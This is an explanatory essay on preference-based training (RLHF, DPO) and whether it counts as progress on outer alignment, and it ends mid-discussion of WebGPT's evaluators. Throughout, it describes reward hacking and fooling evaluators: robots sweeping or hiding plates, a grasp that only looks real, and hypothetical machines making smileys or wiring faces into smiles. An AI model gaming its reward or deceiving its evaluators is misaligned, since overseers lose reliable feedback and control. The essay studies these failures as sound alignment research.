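# Training on human preferences as a solution to hard-to-specify reward functions

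## What reward functions, preference training and outer alignment are

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function assigns a number to what it did, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour that gets high numbers more likely. Researchers call the trained system a policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing an action in every situation. In a video game, the programmer can usually base the reward function directly on the score.

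Many useful behaviours are hard to specify, meaning that people recognise them when they see them but cannot easily write them as a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. A person can tell by looking whether the table is clean, but the reward function can only use what the robot's sensors register, so the programmer has to turn "clean" into a formula over camera images and arm positions. If the formula gives a point for each object that disappears from the tabletop, sweeping the plates onto the floor earns as much as carrying them to the sink, and it is quicker.

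If a person can do the task, the programmer doesn't have to write a formula for the reward. The programmer can train the system to copy a recording of the person, or infer a reward function that would explain what the person did (inverse reinforcement learning). Neither method applies directly when nobody can demonstrate the task, for instance with a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. A person could instead watch the robot and score everything it does, but reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and scoring all of it would be far too expensive. Preference-based training uses a small number of human judgements to train a neural network to predict the rest.

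### The training loop

The method keeps two networks. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which takes in a piece of behaviour and outputs a number, and this number serves as the reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) sets out the procedure as four phases that repeat:

1. The policy acts, and the software stores short stretches of its behaviour. At the start the policy is random, so the table robot merely flails.
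2. The software shows two of these stretches to an evaluator, the person whose judgements train the reward model. The evaluator marks one as better or calls them equal.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model until its numbers agree as well as possible with the judgements collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to get high reward from the reward model. The improved policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new pairs to compare.

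In the 2017 experiments, the stretches were video clips one to two seconds long. The evaluators were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, at an average of three to five seconds per pair, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. If they said they couldn't compare two clips, the software dropped the pair. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

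Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of numerical scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. Collecting comparisons repeatedly during training also matters, because a reward model trained only on early, flailing behavior has had no chance to learn what separates a good attempt at the task from a bad one that looks clever. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, a policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

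To choose which pairs to show, they trained several reward models on different random samples of the judgements. They then picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They describe this as a crude approximation to asking the most informative question, and on some tasks the method did worse than picking pairs at random.

### From comparisons to a reward

The third phase needs a link between "this clip is better" and a number. Christiano and colleagues take it from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Write $R_1$ for the reward that the reward model gives to the first clip, summed over all its moments, and $R_2$ for the same sum over the second clip. The predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip is

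$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If the evaluator does prefer it, the loss (the penalty that the learning algorithm minimizes) is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the evaluator prefers the second clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, and the algorithm makes a larger correction, raising the second sum relative to the first. If the evaluator judges the clips equal, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81. The algorithm changes the network's parameters to reduce the total loss over all the judgements in the database.

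The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the 2017 system rescales the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

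The formula also fits human error badly when the difference is large. Its predicted preference approaches certainty, but people still press the wrong button at some steady rate, even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the 73% in the example becomes 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

The reward model learns only to match evaluators' judgments about pairs of clips, and nothing in the loss refers to the table itself. If plates on the floor are out of shot and evaluators prefer the clip with the emptier tabletop, a reward model that gives high scores to sweeping plates off the table matches their judgments perfectly.

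### The move to language models

Researchers first developed this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on simulated robots and Atari games, and then applied it to language models that summarize text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to written instructions in general. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Here people compare whole answers instead of clips, and the reward model gives each answer a single number. Finally, the team trained the language model to score well on the reward model, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning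 algorithm. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the resulting model follows the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

Language-model training usually adds a restraint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective, for prompts $x$ and answers $y$, as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

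The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those that people have compared. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The KL divergence is also a rough measure of optimization pressure, meaning how far training has pushed a policy towards high reward.

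Rafailov and colleagues then showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. The policy that maximizes this objective has an exact formula in terms of the reward, and turning the formula round gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels when their rewards are subtracted, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the probabilities that the two models give to the two answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the language model directly on the comparisons. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, the implied difference in reward is $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or 0.14. This corresponds to a predicted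 preference of only 53%, so the loss keeps widening the difference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's advantages. The reward is implicit in the policy, but it still comes from people saying which of two answers is better.

### Outer alignment, strict and bounded

Outer alignment concerns whether a reward of this kind is the right one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines the outer alignment problem as eliminating the gap between the objective used in training and the goal that the programmers intended. A trained system may itself search for ways to achieve some objective, and the inner alignment problem concerns the gap that can open between that objective and the one used in training. In the paper's toy example, an agent is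 rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The agent may learn to seek red things rather than doors, in which case it ignores the doors when they are blue.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* roughly distinguishes the two kinds of failure by how the original reward function scores the bad behaviour. If the table robot throws a cloth over the dirty plates and the reward model scores this highly, the failure is one of outer alignment. If the reward model gives it a low score and the robot does it anyway in an unfamiliar kitchen, the failure is one of inner alignment. The test is less clear when the new setting is very different from the old one, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

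In RLHF the training objective is the reward model's output, so outer alignment can fail if the reward model mispredicts the evaluator's judgement or if the evaluator misjudges the behaviour. More comparisons can help with the first problem, but not with the second if every evaluator makes the same mistake.

People use "outer alignment" in two senses, which differ in how closely the objective has to match the intention, and a good deal of disagreement comes from mixing them. In the strict sense, the objective would yield acceptable behaviour however hard training optimized it. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a follow-up post by a co-author of the 2019 paper, calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, is aligned with what people want. In the bounded sense, the objective only has to yield acceptable behaviour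 under the amount of optimization it actually faces. A commenter under another post, *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, says that outcomes should be good enough if the actual AI maximized the reward to the best of its abilities.

An example from the comments on the terminology post shows how the bounded and strict tests can give different results. A weak robot that optimizes for beating someone at chess looks for good moves, but a much stronger robot with the same objective might find that drugging the opponent's tea works better. The objective therefore passes the bounded test for the weak robot but fails the strict test.

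The argument for the bounded standard is that nobody will ever apply unlimited optimization. The commenter who proposed it adds that some schemes use the AI system itself to help evaluators, and such a scheme might work for that system but fail for others. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* goes further, arguing that nobody needs an objective that is safe for a smart agent to optimize directly, and that finding one looks harder than solving the whole alignment problem. One reader objected to the strict definition because a system could score perfectly on any finite set of data by memorizing the answers. The researcher who proposed that definition replied that he meant optimal output on every input the system ever receives, including in deployment, but conceded that the concept starts to break down where the reward function has no clear meaning over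 the whole world.

The advantage of the strict standard is that an objective that meets it stays safe as systems improve. A bounded result holds for one system at one level of optimization pressure, and researchers have to establish it again for the next. Experiments can support a bounded claim, at least for the situations they cover. A single clear failure can refute a strict claim, but no finite number of training runs can establish one.

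This leaves open whether preference-based training solves the specification problem, so that people can get behaviour they recognise but cannot write down. It also leaves open whether the more capable systems it produces count as progress on outer alignment.

Neither a yes nor a no to the first question settles the second. When Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips from comparisons alone, the learned reward was good enough for that behaviour, at that level of optimization, with evaluators who could see what mattered in a short clip. This is some evidence for outer alignment in the bounded sense. It doesn't establish outer alignment in the strict sense, because harder training might reach behaviour that the reward model rates highly and people would reject, a problem called overoptimization. A capability gain, meaning an increase in what a system can do whatever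 its training objective, is weaker evidence. For example, a table robot with a better grip clears plates faster whether it takes them to the sink or hides them under a cloth. A policy can also fail at a task because the reinforcement learning algorithm never finds the right behaviour, even when the reward model would have rated that behaviour highest.

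## The view that learned rewards are real progress on specification

People who count preference-based training as progress on specification usually start with the 2017 experiments. Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the system, and then on behaviours that had none. With the hidden reward functions, they could measure how much performance a system loses when it has to learn from comparisons. The behaviours without a reward function are closer to the method's purpose, but people could judge those results only by watching.

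### Recovering a reward that already exists

For each of eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, the researchers trained a policy on comparisons alone, then scored its behaviour with the hidden reward function. For comparison, they also trained a policy directly on that reward function with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then replaced the human with a simulated evaluator, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Because this program makes no mistakes, human error can't be the reason if a policy trained on its choices still falls short of ordinary reinforcement learning.

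Many of these environments normally end an episode when the robot falls over, so an algorithm can learn that falling is bad without seeing any reward. The researchers first had to remove these endings from the robotics tasks. They put a penalty into the hidden reward instead, so that the policy had to learn about falling from the comparisons.

On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on average, but it was less stable and results varied more between runs. The true rewards were simple formulas, mostly weighted sums of distances, positions and speeds. Nobody needed a new method to specify these tasks, and the researchers chose them because they could measure the outcome.

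With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, even though the learned reward only imitates the true one. The researchers suggest this is because the reward model gives credit to any behaviour that usually comes before high reward. For example, a hopping robot might earn some reward for crouching before a jump, and so get useful feedback sooner. This is called reward shaping. The researchers also say the gain may come from incidental changes in the scale of the rewards or in the learning algorithm's settings.

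Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a simulated walking robot, where human comparisons worked much better. The researchers had asked evaluators to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. In this case, people following a plain English instruction specified the behaviour better than the hand-written bonus did.

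Small differences between human and simulated evaluators mean little, because each human curve comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robotics tasks and three on the Atari games. One author also supplied the comparisons for two of the eight robotics tasks.

The Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons per game, and the results varied a good deal:

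| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
| --- | --- |
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 simulated comparisons |
| Seaquest | Came near it with simulated comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came near it with simulated comparisons, but never beat the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially with simulated comparisons, but never matched it |
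| Enduro | Did better than the same algorithm with human comparisons |

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suspected that labelling errors and disagreements between contractors on the same run caused the shortfall. Contractors also worked at an uneven pace, so many comparisons could cover one narrow part of a game.

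Qbert is the clearest failure. With a simulated evaluator, the policy came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the algorithm could learn the game from comparisons. The researchers attribute the failure to short clips of Qbert being confusing and hard for a person to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that in "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". This is harsher on Breakout than the paper, which reports scores of 20, or 50 with enough simulated comparisons.

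In Enduro, a driving game, the player scores by overtaking other cars. A policy that steers at random rarely overtakes one, so at first the score gives the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which guided the policy through the early stage. Leike and colleagues describe the final result as superhuman.

These experiments also made training on human feedback look affordable. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, most machine learning researchers its writer talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. The reward model cut the amount of human feedback needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

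### Behaviours with no given reward

A method that merely recovers known rewards wouldn't solve the specification problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three behaviours for which the environments had no reward function, with the same parameters as before:

- Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. It landed upright and then did another.
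- Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, learned to move forward while standing on one leg, from 800 comparisons in under an hour.
- In Enduro, a policy learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons and four million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it.

The robot practised for much longer than the people spent judging it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, which the computer ran much faster than real time.

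The Enduro result is good evidence that the comparisons specified the behaviour. The game's own score rewards overtaking, so a policy that had somehow learned from the score would have driven past the other cars. The researchers only had to choose different clips to get the opposite behaviour. To write a reward for that behaviour by hand, a programmer would first need a way to locate the other cars on the screen.

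All three results depend on the judgement of the people who ran the experiment. They supplied the comparisons themselves and published videos, with no numerical measure of how good a backflip was. Leike and colleagues say a non-expert could teach the system behaviours such as the backflip in as little as half an hour, but the paper reports no experiment in which a non-expert did so. The contractors' results on the standard tasks make it plausible that a non-expert could have taught the backflip too. Comparing two-second clips requires no knowledge of the algorithm, but the person must be able to see what matters in them. This can be difficult, as OpenAI also reported a robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

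### The hand-written backflip

A common retelling of the backflip goes further than the evidence, and says that nobody could write a reward function for it, or that the robot crashes if anyone tries. In fact OpenAI published a hand-written reward function that works. In mathematical notation it is

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,v + 0.05\,s).$$

Here $b$ is the speed at which the robot's body rotates backwards and $h$ is its height. The quantity $v$ is the sum of each motor command times the speed of its joint, so it is large when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving. Finally, $s$ is the speed at which the robot travels backwards.

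Rotation multiplies everything else, so a robot that jumps without rotating gets no reward. If $b$ is 5, $h$ is 1 and the other two terms are zero, the reward is $5 \times 1.3$, or 6.5. At a height of 1.5, the same rotation earns $5 \times 1.45$, or 7.25. The policy therefore earns a reward for spinning backwards, and a higher one for doing it high in the air. The formula has no term for landing upright, which the policy trained on comparisons learned to do every time.

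The team spent two hours writing this function. They report that the robot succeeds at the backflip but that the result is "a lot less elegant" than the one from human feedback. Whoever wrote the function had to know which sensor reading gives the rotation speed, think to include height and motor effort, and choose the three weights, while the person who compared clips only had to recognise a better backflip.

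So the experiment shows that comparisons specified the backflip better and in less time than the formula, though the formula could specify it too. This claim rests on one behaviour and one team, whose members judged the elegance of their own two results. They didn't report what another hour of work on the formula would have achieved. The time for the comparisons also excludes the work of building the system that learns rewards.

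The correction helps the case for learned rewards in one way. Without a hand-written reward for the backflip, the claim that the learned reward did better would be a guess. Because OpenAI published its hand-written formula, anyone can train the robot on it and compare the results. The advantage of learned rewards is also likely to grow as behaviour gets harder to put into a formula. A backflip is mostly rotation, which a single sensor reading can measure, but a programmer trying to reward polite answers to rude questions would have no comparable reading to start from.

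### Withstanding more optimization

The general argument for this view starts from the observation that every reward function so far seems to fail at some level of optimization pressure, $d^*$, where the policy finds behaviour that scores well but that people would reject. Strict outer alignment requires that no such level exist, while bounded outer alignment requires only that training stop before reaching it.

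Defenders of RLHF propose to measure progress by $d^*$. They claim that learned rewards withstand more optimization than the reward functions people used before. They count this as progress even though the breaking point is still finite, just as a bridge that carries ten tonnes is better than one that carries two even though it still has a limit.

The table robot shows why a learned reward might fail later than a hand-written one. Under the hand-written formula, even a clumsy robot may discover by accident that sweeping plates onto the floor gets a high reward. If evaluators can see the floor, they will mark clips of this as worse, and the reward model will learn to score them low. The robot then has to find behavior that fools the reward model or the evaluators, which normally takes more searching.

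Much of the argument depends on comparing learned rewards with earlier ones. Before RLHF, researchers trained systems on the scores of Go, StarCraft and Atari games. In more complex environments they also used general-purpose rewards, such as curiosity, which rewards the system for reaching situations it can't yet predict, or empowerment, which rewards it for keeping control over what happens next. A game score can still work under heavy optimization, but defenders of learned rewards attribute this to the simplicity of the game, where it is hard to do anything really bad. A curiosity reward works in richer settings but contains no information about what people want, so a robot that maximized curiosity in a kitchen might well break plates to see how they shatter.

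Learned rewards therefore have the advantage where no exact formula exists, and the claim can't be that they withstand more optimization on every task. If the aim is to win at Pong, the score already measures success exactly, and a reward model can at best match it. Politeness, one of the defenders' examples, is complicated, and small changes of wording can spoil it, yet training on human judgements produced chatbots that are polite most of the time.

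Repeated feedback strengthens the argument, because the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy does and small changes to it, rather than about every conceivable behaviour. Any one version of the reward model would fail if the policy were optimised hard enough against it, but fresh comparisons produce a corrected version before that happens. Leike and colleagues make the related point that a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour as it appears. They also found that this depends on continued feedback, since the endless rallies in Pong appeared when feedback stopped early.

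Some defenders go further and argue that a reward signal only has to leave people alive and in charge, because they can then find and fix the remaining faults as they do with other technologies. If RLHF provides such a signal, then in their view it has solved the most important part of outer alignment. This argument assumes that the faults become apparent while people can still act on them. The 2017 experiments can't test that assumption, because the worst outcome in them was a bad video.

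Defenders of the more careful version of the argument promise nothing about very capable systems. They expect the breaking point to rise further with better human feedback and with debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They leave open whether it will rise as far as the amount of optimization needed to train systems that can do most alignment research themselves.

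This seems a reasonable standard for progress, and it fits how people judge other safety measures. Critics object that every gain in capability would then count as progress on alignment. A more immediate problem is that Christiano and colleagues compared how well policies performed after a given amount of training, not how far each reward could be pushed before it failed. Showing that a learned reward withstands more than a hand-written one would require pushing both until they fail. The backflip would be a convenient test case because both kinds of reward exist for it.

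### Whether anyone doubted that values could go into a reward

The remaining argument for this view is historical. If alignment researchers once doubted that anyone could put human values into a form a machine can optimize, and systems now come close to doing so, then part of the problem is easier than they expected.

A well-known source of this doubt is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky imagines a device that makes any outcome more likely if the user can specify it. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he tells the device to maximize her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each correction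 leaves other bad outcomes open, until the wish becomes an enormous table of his judgements on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The distance from the building is a hand-written reward function, and it fails in much the same way as the table robot's. Preference-based training looks like a direct answer, because the user judges a few thousand entries of the table and a reward model predicts the rest. But the essay also contains a warning about feedback. The device has a regret button and puts avoiding a press above almost everything else, yet a burning beam kills the user before he can press it.

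Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), used this history to make an argument about the evidence from language models. He separates three things that people often confuse: whether a system understands human values, meaning it could predict what people would approve of; whether people have a function they can consult to find out how good an outcome is; and whether a system cares about that function, meaning it acts to maximize it. A system that only understands values might lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding doesn't give people a function to use.

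Barnett argues that MIRI researchers expected it to be hard both to get a usable function and to make an AI care about it. He cites a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

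Barnett points out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. It also gave sensible answers to moral questions, in a form people could read. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its reply as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that it had completely solved the problem of specifying them.

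This is more relevant to preference-based training because of how language models learn a reward. Stephen McAleese, commenting under the post, noted that an earlier project on summarizing text built its reward model from a pretrained language model, so the reward model should contain the language model's knowledge. If so, evaluators don't have to teach it from scratch what an insult is. Their comparisons only have to indicate which of the things it can already distinguish should raise the score.

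Barnett's argument can also be stated in terms of information. Let $K(V)$ be the length of the shortest program that reproduces a person's value judgements $V$. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that this length is finite but large. Now let $K(V \mid M)$ be the length of the shortest program that reproduces $V$ when it can query a language model $M$. If $M$ already answers moral questions well, the program only needs an instruction to query it, so $K(V \mid M)$ may be tiny even though $K(V)$ is huge. Barnett accepted a commenter's summary of the debate along these lines as reasonably accurate.

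Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He thought it would be hard to shape the system's preferences. In a May 2024 preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he added that the essay is about the complexity of what people would have to make a superintelligence want, and has nothing to do with what it could understand. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said MIRI never doubted a superintelligence could understand what people want, and that his claim was about the usable function.

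Barnett seems to be right on this narrow point, because a reply about understanding does not address his claim about the function. But the historical record supports him less clearly than the *Fantasia* example suggests. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, calls it implausible if not impossible to write out people's full intentions by hand. It then compares the task to recognising cats in pictures, where nobody can program the rule directly but a system can learn it from examples. It suggests that systems could learn values in the same way. The strongest doubt was about writing values down by hand, and learning them from data was already the proposed solution.

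Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceding that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted AI would get so good at language so early, before it could match humans in general science. Barnett guesses that they had expected this ability to arrive just before human-level AI, too late to help anyone specify an objective. Because it came early, designers can use a model's grasp of ordinary concepts while systems are still weak enough to correct.

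Other critics question how much the function is worth. One commenter said that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. Defenders of Barnett's position answered that a stranger on the phone is slower than the system, lacks the context of the decision and couldn't take it all in. They said a language model inside the system could read the system's whole chain of reasoning and respond at every step. These differences would make a model more practical to consult, but they don't show that its judgement would be more reliable than the stranger's.

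Another objection is that the wrong things are easy to learn. A safe objective for a very powerful system might have to include having little impact on the world or accepting correction from people. One reply argued that these aren't ordinary human values and so aren't in the training data. Another commenter responded that people write about both ideas, so a model can learn the concepts from text even if few people live by them. Learning from text seems enough for a first definition, but that doesn't establish that the model would apply the definition correctly in situations unlike any that people have written about.

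Another reply is that a usable function must specify something that stays good when a far more powerful system optimizes it, and that answering moral questions as well as an ordinary person falls well short of this. Barnett anticipated this reply and called the standard unreasonable. He also thinks it is stricter than the one in Yudkowsky's essay, where the judgements missing from the wish are already in the user's own brain. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because some who insist on the stricter standard also think that designers should direct a system towards what people would judge good rather than try to describe goodness themselves. Preference-based training is a crude attempt to do this.

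Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, accepted that current language models do care about people's preferences, but said that the problem was always to make powerful systems care robustly. He wanted that concern to generalize correctly, so that the system doesn't merely maximize approval, and to survive a large increase in optimization pressure. Barnett describes GPT-4 answering people's questions. Nobody had trained a stronger system to find outcomes that GPT-4 would rate highly, so his examples support the claim that a learned value function can be good in ordinary cases, but don't show how much optimization pressure it can withstand.

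## The view that preference training leaves outer alignment where it was

Critics of preference-based training accept that people taught a simulated robot to do backflips by comparing clips, but deny that this was any progress on outer alignment. They argue that the method leaves open what people should reward, that it rewards behaviour for looking good, and that it relies on an imperfect model of human judgement.

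### The reward button

Reinforcement learning takes its name from animal training, in which a trainer gives food for behaviour he wants repeated. In an online discussion of why researchers disagree so sharply about RLHF, one critic argued that RLHF applies the same method to a machine. A person presses a button to deliver reward, but the method does not specify when to press it. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post that collects arguments from this discussion and others, states the objection as "RLHF is not a specification, only a process."

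The usual mathematical description of RLHF makes the gap easy to locate. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the evaluator's judgement as

$$y = f(\mathcal{H}, x, \epsilon),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the evaluator, $x$ is the behaviour and $\epsilon$ is random error. How the evaluator gets from $x$ to $y$ is up to the people who run the training. Defenders cite the two Enduro policies, one that overtook other cars and one that kept level with them, as evidence that comparisons can specify behaviour. A critic can reply that the evaluators supplied the whole specification.

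### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

Defenders asked whether anyone had worried about rewards that come from people rather than from written formulas. Critics pointed to an argument that began long before RLHF. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build the trained recogniser into more intelligent machines to provide their reward. The recogniser would do much the same job as a modern reward model.

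Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 that huge numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a reward, and that the machine would seem to work until it could replace people with them. Hibbard (2003) replied in the email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that only a crude stimulus-response loop would behave this way. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, freedom and friends. He said that he responded to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

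The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone intended. A superintelligent machine would notice that a smiley differs from a face, but it might still count both as smiles. Yudkowsky (2006) explained in the email *Re: Two draft papers* why training wouldn't correct this. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody marks one as "not a smile". Once it can make them, it can make so many that they far outweigh the programmers' frowns.

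Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, puts numbers on the problem. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every image into yes or no, which gives $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible concepts. Each new labelled image rules out half of them, so a million labels leave

$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536} - 1{,}000{,}000}$$

concepts that fit the data perfectly. Which one the machine adopts depends on how it generalizes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story whose source he never found. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed a test on photographs they had held back. But they had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

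Hibbard (2006), in a later email, accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own. He still thought the problem could be solved, because people broadly agree on what counts as a human and a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the consensus. His 2004 version had already replaced the fixed recogniser with a machine that keeps learning what happiness looks like and is rewarded for this learning when people agree. This is closer to RLHF with repeated comparisons. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a powerful machine could mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

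Language models are evidence for Hibbard's view of how machines generalize, since they grasp ordinary concepts well. But critics point out that people still find unusual inputs that make these models go wrong, and a policy under heavy optimization would search for such inputs.

Better generalization doesn't help with Yudkowsky's other objection. Even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could surgically wire people's faces into permanent smiles, because a smile is only a sign of happiness. RLHF is less vulnerable to this problem than Hibbard's design, because its evaluators judge the behaviour itself and would rate a clip of the surgery as worse. One defender doubted that the smiley-face example is much evidence about RLHF, since nobody would train an advanced system on such a narrow reward.

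Critics also cite *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), which repeats the objection for a machine that learns "happiness" from labelled camera images. The general thesis behind the objection is that human values have no simple core. *Complexity of value* contrasts this with finding the truth. A system that learns to answer many different questions correctly probably picks up a general method it can use on new ones. If goodness has no simple core, a system that has learned to behave well on three kinds of problem may still behave badly on a fourth, and more comparisons on familiar problems would give little assurance about unfamiliar ones.

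Some of the older doubts did extend to learned rewards. In a passage Hibbard quotes in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote with a co-author that learning goals from reward and punishment "may be no easier" than specifying them. Hibbard called this overly pessimistic, because people learn what others value by spending a long time close to them. MIRI's 2017 agenda, which came from the same circle as Muehlhauser, later proposed learning values from data.

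### The dispute over WebGPT's evaluators

The best reply to the reward-button argument came from a researcher who worked on *WebGPT* (2021), a language model that answers questions by searching the web and citing what it finds. The researcher agreed that outer alignment in RLHF depends entirely on what the evaluators reward, but argued that most of the work in RLHF is getting people to reward the right thing on enough examples. On this view, it makes little sense to say that RLHF doesn't address outer alignment.

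The two then argued about how carefully evaluators work. The critic had described RLHF in practice as hiring workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and having them think for a few seconds. The researcher answered that WebGPT's contractors were generally well educated and had a 17-page manual. They had to pass a trial that the team checked by hand, and spent an average of 10 minutes on each comparison. The critic conceded that "seconds" should have been "minutes", but thought the rest of the description was accurate. Most Mechanical Turk workers have degrees too, and in the critic's revised summary they get about half an hour of training.

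Each could cite a real experiment. In 2017, evaluators did take three to five seconds per pair. The appendix to *WebGPT* confirms the 10 minutes per comparison, but it also says the paid trial lasted a few hours, so half an hour of training is too low for that project. At 10 minutes each, its 21,548 comparisons took about 3,600 hours, compared with about five hours for the 5,500 comparisons on an Atari game. The researcher estimated that careful data collection took about a third of the effort on WebGPT, or two thirds including the citations that help evaluators check answers.

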